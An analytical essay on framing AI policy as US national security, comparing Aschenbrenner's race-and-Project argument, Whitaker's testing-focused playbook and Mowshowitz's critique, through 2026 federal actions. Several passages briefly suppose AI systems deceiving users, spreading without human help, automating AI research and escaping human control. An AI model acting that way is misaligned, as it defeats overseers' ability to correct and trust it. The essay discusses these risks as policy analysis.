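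Chinese labs have narrowed the gap in models anyway, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and does not require espionage. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official called it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Keeping a model's weights in a guarded building does not prevent distillation, because customers who buy access to the model still receive its answers.

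Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory because superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Robot police would never mutiny, and AI could look for disloyalty in every citizen. He admits that he does not know the Communist Party's intentions and bases his case on its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs. Whitaker gives the subject a few lines, in which he warns of surveillance states and writes that no "responsible approach to AI" would let America's adversaries win. Mowshowitz observes that someone who doubts this premise should want a different policy but still expect American officials to act as if it were true.

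Aschenbrenner thinks arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating could not change the outcome. He thinks cheating would be irresistible if a lead of a few months in AI decided everything. He would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win, partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. China would get a share of AI's peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. Until then, he wants the United States to hold a lead of about two years, which would leave time to pause for safety work, while a two-month lead would not.

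Mowshowitz objects most strongly to this last step. He thinks the plan is too likely to end with humanity losing control of AI, and he is less willing than Aschenbrenner to give up on alternatives. The extra time helps only if controlling superintelligence requires it and a year or two is enough. If the problem is easier than that, the race was an unnecessary risk. Mowshowitz also sees a way to an agreement that Aschenbrenner misses, because government projects would leave only a few parties to negotiate with, and those parties could enforce a deal on everyone else. Aschenbrenner, who reviewed a draft of Mowshowitz's response, agreed that his path was risky but saw no better one.

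Whitaker's recommendations rely on less of this argument than Aschenbrenner's Project, which depends on all four premises. Better security and more electricity make sense for a country that wants to stay ahead, whether or not a treaty is possible.

### The Project and the limited state

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner presents the government programme mainly as a prediction. The Pentagon might deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he does not expect soldiers to take them over. Labs, cloud companies and government might form a joint venture, which the firms would join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the danger had passed, as they did with nuclear power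 and jet airliners.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why the government should be in charge. He argues that only the state can protect model weights from a determined foreign power. A chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts and constitutions have long restrained armies. During the intelligence explosion, someone would also have to decide within days whether to delay a training run over doubtful safety results while a rival raced ahead. Aschenbrenner compares this to fighting a war and doubts that regulators could keep up. He is not confident that the government would handle it well either.

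In Whitaker's plan, the government's role is mostly to test and monitor AI. He wants models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be evaluated for several dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, superhuman persuasion and the ability to "survive and spread" without human help. If models trained with ten times as much computation proved harmless, the threshold would rise. Developers would report cases in which AI did or could have done major harm, acted autonomously in unintended ways or deceived users. Whitaker bases this requirement on a 2022 law that makes operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks within 72 hours.

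He also wants BIS to have clear authority over the free release of model weights and the renting of computing power to foreign companies, which it may not be able to control now. BIS would not use these powers at once, partly because a Chinese company that trains on American servers depends on the United States and is easier to monitor. If tests showed that models had powerful weapons capabilities, or could easily acquire them, BIS would ban their export and stop customers from hostile countries from training similar ones on American servers. Since anyone abroad can download published weights, the export ban would in effect end the open release of such models. Whitaker is much vaguer about a dangerous model that stays in the country, and asks only for "further planning" on how to deploy it safely.

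Aschenbrenner says that proposals for licensing, safety standards and a public computing cloud for academics make a "category error", because they treat superintelligence as an ordinary technology. Whitaker proposes both the standards and the cloud, with at least $100 million for the cloud. Yet Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. Much of their disagreement about the role of government therefore comes from their different forecasts.

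The idea of a government AGI project soon gained official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner's essays with bringing the idea into the mainstream, and describes a call by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed such a project in their paper "Superintelligence Strategy". They argued that China would not stand by while America gained permanent superiority, and might sabotage the project.

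Another objection is that secrecy helps only if the government can keep rivals from repeating some difficult step. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that building the software that turns models into agents is unlikely to be such a step, because a few engineers at one start-up built an effective version in months. This objection applies especially to unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner counts among the secrets worth protecting. It is weaker for expensive training methods that a rival could discover only through many large experiments.

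### Federal action in 2026

The government has since taken several steps that resemble Whitaker's proposals more than the Project. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. Whitaker wanted testing to be compulsory above his threshold, so the order is less demanding on paper than his proposal.

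The Commerce Department went further on 12 June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also describes how OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Whitaker also proposed using export law, but only after tests against set criteria had shown a danger. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, so outsiders can't easily judge whether anything like his condition applied.

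The rule on remote access to chips came into force on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that companies now need licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule closes much of the gap in BIS's powers that Whitaker identified, but it does not require a finding that particular models are dangerous. Whitaker wanted to wait for such a finding because American cloud companies could watch what their Chinese customers were doing, a reason that is weaker for data centres overseas. The Business Times reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely.

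None of these measures puts the government in charge of research, and the leading labs remain separate companies. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2026 or 2027 and to have one running by 2028. Mowshowitz was not sure that officials would understand the stakes in time. Officials have now shown that they will take a frontier model off the market, but that is a much smaller step than building one.

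## National security as the frame for AI policy

Whitaker and Aschenbrenner both ask officials to treat AI as a matter of national security. In this frame, the main dangers are that China overtakes the United States and that hostile governments, terrorists or criminals get hold of powerful models. Safety advocates usually start from the danger that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, whichever country builds them. Whitaker only alludes to this danger. Aschenbrenner names it explicitly, but thinks the United States can deal with it only by staying ahead.

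### Two versions of a third way

In 2024 much of the public argument about AI was between two groups. Safety advocates, many of them from the effective altruism and rationalist movements, warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some wanted to pause development. The "effective accelerationists", or e/accs, whose name parodies effective altruism, wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. Whitaker told City Journal that this was largely "a fake fight" between people of different temperaments, and that he wanted to "carve out a third way".

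He credits the safety advocates with noticing around 2010 how important AI would be. He also accepts that any automated system, such as a heat-sensing missile, can go wrong in ways its makers did not predict. But he accuses safety advocates of "myopia" for concentrating on the chance that AI attacks people while neglecting what it could do to jobs and the balance of power. He criticizes the accelerationists for expecting too little of AI. Many of them think it will matter about as much as the internet did, and doubt that it will ever do most of the world's intellectual work.

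Aschenbrenner had used the same phrase, "a third way", two months earlier in *Parting Thoughts*, the last essay of *Situational Awareness*, to describe a position he calls AGI realism. He is much ruder about both camps than Whitaker is. He says the "doomers" saw AGI coming, but their thinking has "become ossified" and they ignore the threat from dictatorships. He calls the e/accs "dilettantes" who deny the risks of AGI by denying AGI itself. AGI realism has three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and the people in charge must not "screw it up".

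The last tenet covers loss of control. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, but he writes that failure during a rapid intelligence explosion "could easily be catastrophic". This is partly why he wants a lead long enough to allow a pause.

Whitaker is much milder than Aschenbrenner. He writes that systems trained by trial and error may be more likely to develop unintended behaviours, and that the usual way of controlling models breaks down once they become superhuman. Better methods will then be "critical for national security". He doesn't say what might happen without them.

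### Mowshowitz's assessment of the playbook

Mowshowitz reviewed the playbook in the newsletter issue "AI #75" and claimed there that Aschenbrenner had a hand in it. Phib reposted the passage on the Effective Altruism Forum and predicted that national security would become a major and perhaps dominant influence on AI policy.

Mowshowitz calls Whitaker's principles "remarkably good" and agrees with most of the proposals. He would also leave narrow AI systems largely alone, test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and make DNA companies check their customers. He strongly agrees that BIS needs power over cloud computing and published model weights, and that a model too dangerous to export is too dangerous to publish. The remaining question is how dangerous a model must be before publication is restricted. He thinks Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen would never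 accept such a limit.

Mowshowitz also points out that Whitaker's plan is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, the AI safety bill then before the California legislature. Whitaker's tests could stop a company from releasing a model, while the bill required only that companies do their own testing. Yet Tyler Cowen, who strongly opposes government oversight of frontier training, linked to the playbook. Mowshowitz finds it remarkable how much the justification changes people's reaction to similar proposals. Cowen's link is only slight evidence that the security frame wins over opponents of regulation, because linking to a plan does not mean endorsing it.

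Mowshowitz's main objection is that Whitaker presents AI policy "entirely in nationalistic terms", though less so than OpenAI's Sam Altman did in a Washington Post article that July. He writes that the threats Whitaker describes all come from other people, whether a foreign army, a terrorist with a bioweapon or a cybercriminal. He considers these dangers real but worries more about AI speeding up AI research until nobody can keep up, and about competition pushing people to hand real control to machines, both of which could happen sooner if countries fear foreign rivals.

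This goes slightly too far, because Whitaker's tests and incident reports would also cover AI that spreads by itself or deceives its users. But his test criteria do not include the ability to automate AI research, the ability that worries Mowshowitz most.

Mowshowitz also notes that Whitaker discusses AGI in the first half of the playbook, then proposes policy for a world in which AI remains an ordinary, if strategically vital, tool. The section on jobs supports this reading. Whitaker says AI might replace human labour in much of the economy, but he considers this too uncertain to justify government action and asks the White House for a yearly report. In Whitaker's defence, he describes his principles as "only detailed sketches" and wants the government to have enough expertise to move quickly in a crisis.

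According to Mowshowitz, a reader new to the subject would not learn from the playbook that human extinction or the permanent loss of human power was possible. He fears that security officials could adopt Whitaker's programme without understanding the reasons for its precautions. They might then weaken or drop every protection except those against a rival, and push even harder for the measures that speed up AI. He compares this with how officials treated nuclear weapons, citing *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg's book about American nuclear war planning.

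Mowshowitz concedes that merely mentioning these dangers in Washington had come to provoke "allergic reactions". This is probably the best argument for Whitaker's reticence, since officials might have refused to consider the same precautions if he had tied them to those dangers. Mowshowitz accepts that the security case was strong enough for the moment, but he does not think it will last.

### When the same measure has two justifications

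If officials restrict exports for national security rather than to prevent extinction, Mowshowitz asks, "Is it not the same policy?" He answers that it effectively is, at least for now, but that the difference will show in later decisions.

The difference soon appeared in chip export policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by arguing that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. Whitaker makes a similar argument for letting Chinese companies rent American servers. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to preserve an American advantage, but it would not persuade someone who supported the controls because they thought more computing power anywhere brings uncontrollable AI closer.

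Export limits also do little about a dangerous model that is kept in the United States. A guarded data centre in Virginia is the right place for the model if the worry is theft, but guards don't remove the danger if nobody can control it.

Safety research supports Mowshowitz's claim better. Whitaker wants more public money for scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise other AI, and for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. A method for detecting when a model is lying would work equally well whether a science agency or the Pentagon funded it.

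The funder's motive still affects which problems researchers work on and who may read the results. A defence agency may mainly want a model that soldiers can rely on, and it may classify what it learns. But if a Chinese lab could lose control of an AI system and endanger everyone, the United States should want Chinese engineers to have the best safety methods. Whitaker says the research would create public goods for the whole industry, which suggests publishing it. But he also lists it alongside better ways to protect lab secrets from foreign spies, and he does not say which safety methods, if any, should be secret.

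### Defending the nation or defending humanity

Phib recommends another forum post, "Against Aschenbrenner", for the argument that national security is the wrong frame altogether. The post draws on securitisation theory, from international relations. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) explains that the theory treats security as a status people give to an issue. Someone presents the issue as a threat to survival that calls for extraordinary measures, and if the audience agrees, normally unacceptable measures become possible. The forum post gives the example of a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station, but it might well attack the launch site of a missile that killed five.

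Anyone who calls something a threat must also say what it threatens. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten issues, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, that people had presented as threats to all of humanity. He found that governments failed to deal with them when the great powers put their own national security first. One example is the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States still had one.

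The post's author argues that Aschenbrenner encourages the same kind of failure. "Situational Awareness" uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it usually presents China as the enemy, rather than superintelligence itself. Once officials think national survival depends on winning, they are unlikely to consider a pause or a joint international project. The post's author also doubts that they would use a lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hopes. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and American politicians in the late 1950s warned of a "missile gap" when the United States was well ahead.

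This last objection is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner, because his case for racing safely depends on leaders who will stop to check their work. The word counts are weaker evidence, since a writer can take a danger seriously without using the word "humanity". Sears's findings also need care, because he counts a case as a failure only if governments did not do enough about the danger, which makes a bad outcome part of the definition. Great powers may also be quickest to invoke national security over the technologies they would already find hardest to give up. And the two motives can work together, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because it served their own security.

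### Whether predicting a race helps to cause one

The post's author also argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help bring about the contest he describes. Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain how in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. A rival would then have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

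Even a country that avoided war could lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies. If the country kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government should prefer mutual restraint to a race.

They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing, no matter what the other does. Leaders' beliefs about their rivals can therefore decide the outcome of a trust dilemma, and a widely read prediction that China will race gives American officials a reason to start.

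The usual reply is that the rivalry exists regardless of what commentators write. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, say governments already see AI as a route to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change this. If a test showed that a model was good at hacking, they argue, armies would want it more. They also think a treaty would be useless without a way to verify compliance. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could verify it because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful now that the companies building the most capable models also sell them to the public.

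The security frame is also older than Aschenbrenner's essays. In the 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the commission's executive director described its mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", chaired the commission. The first broad controls on chip exports to China followed in October 2022.

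But as Katzke and Futerman point out, a general rivalry over technology is not the same as a race to superintelligence. They think the United States can keep a broad technological lead without such a race. Whitaker's recommendations fit that broader aim, even though he calls AI "the defining arms race of our time". The reply is therefore a stronger defense of Whitaker than of Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to reach superintelligence first.

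### From the 2024 memorandum to the AI Action Plan

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, three months after the playbook came out. He wanted the United States to lead in the technology, use it for defence and help set international rules. He also directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and also whether they could carry out malicious acts by themselves or automate the development of other models with such abilities. A security document could evidently include some of Mowshowitz's concerns.

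A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* went much further. Its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was already "racing towards AGI". The 793-page report contains no evidence for this and mentions AGI only in the parts that recommend the programme. Katzke and Futerman, who cite Aschenbrenner's essays as a leading statement of the same view, wrote in December that it was gaining influence but had not yet greatly affected military or industrial policy.

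"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, argues against that programme on national-security grounds. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites would easily spot a secret compound in the desert, and that a large share of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. They want governments to make the threat of sabotage clear enough to deter any bid for AI dominance. They list loss of control as a national-security threat alongside rival states and terrorists, and call it the likely result of fully automating AI research at top speed. Whitaker largely left this danger out, though the security frame did not require him to.

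Hendrycks and colleagues also share Mowshowitz's fear that competition makes people less cautious. They think officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10% if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of setting the atmosphere on fire.

The Trump administration dropped one of the precautions Whitaker wanted to keep. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its requirement to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Three days later he made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship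 and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His department said the centre would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and did not mention models that act by themselves or automate AI research.

This is close to what Mowshowitz predicted, but the security frame was only one cause. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, which it accused of holding back innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Lutnick treated national security as a pretext for regulation, so the frame protected the precautions less than Whitaker might have hoped.

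The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Like Whitaker, the White House wanted faster permits for data centres, tighter enforcement of chip controls and customer screening by DNA companies. It kept government testing for security risks and proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead work on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. It justified this research by arguing that the military would struggle to use models whose behaviour nobody could predict. Research that safety advocates had long wanted therefore survived under a different justification, as Mowshowitz had thought it could.

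Critics saw a different danger in the administration's approach. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the claim that AI leadership is national security as "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies had learned to use this claim. Amazon, for example, told the government that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve security. Axios (2025) found that politicians in both parties wanted to beat China, while neither the administration nor Congress planned much regulation.

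Mowshowitz feared that the national-security frame would bring a steady slide towards acceleration, but officials have also used it to hold back a leading American lab. In June 2026 they used export controls, a national-security power, to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Mowshowitz was right, though, that precautions against human enemies would survive more easily than others.
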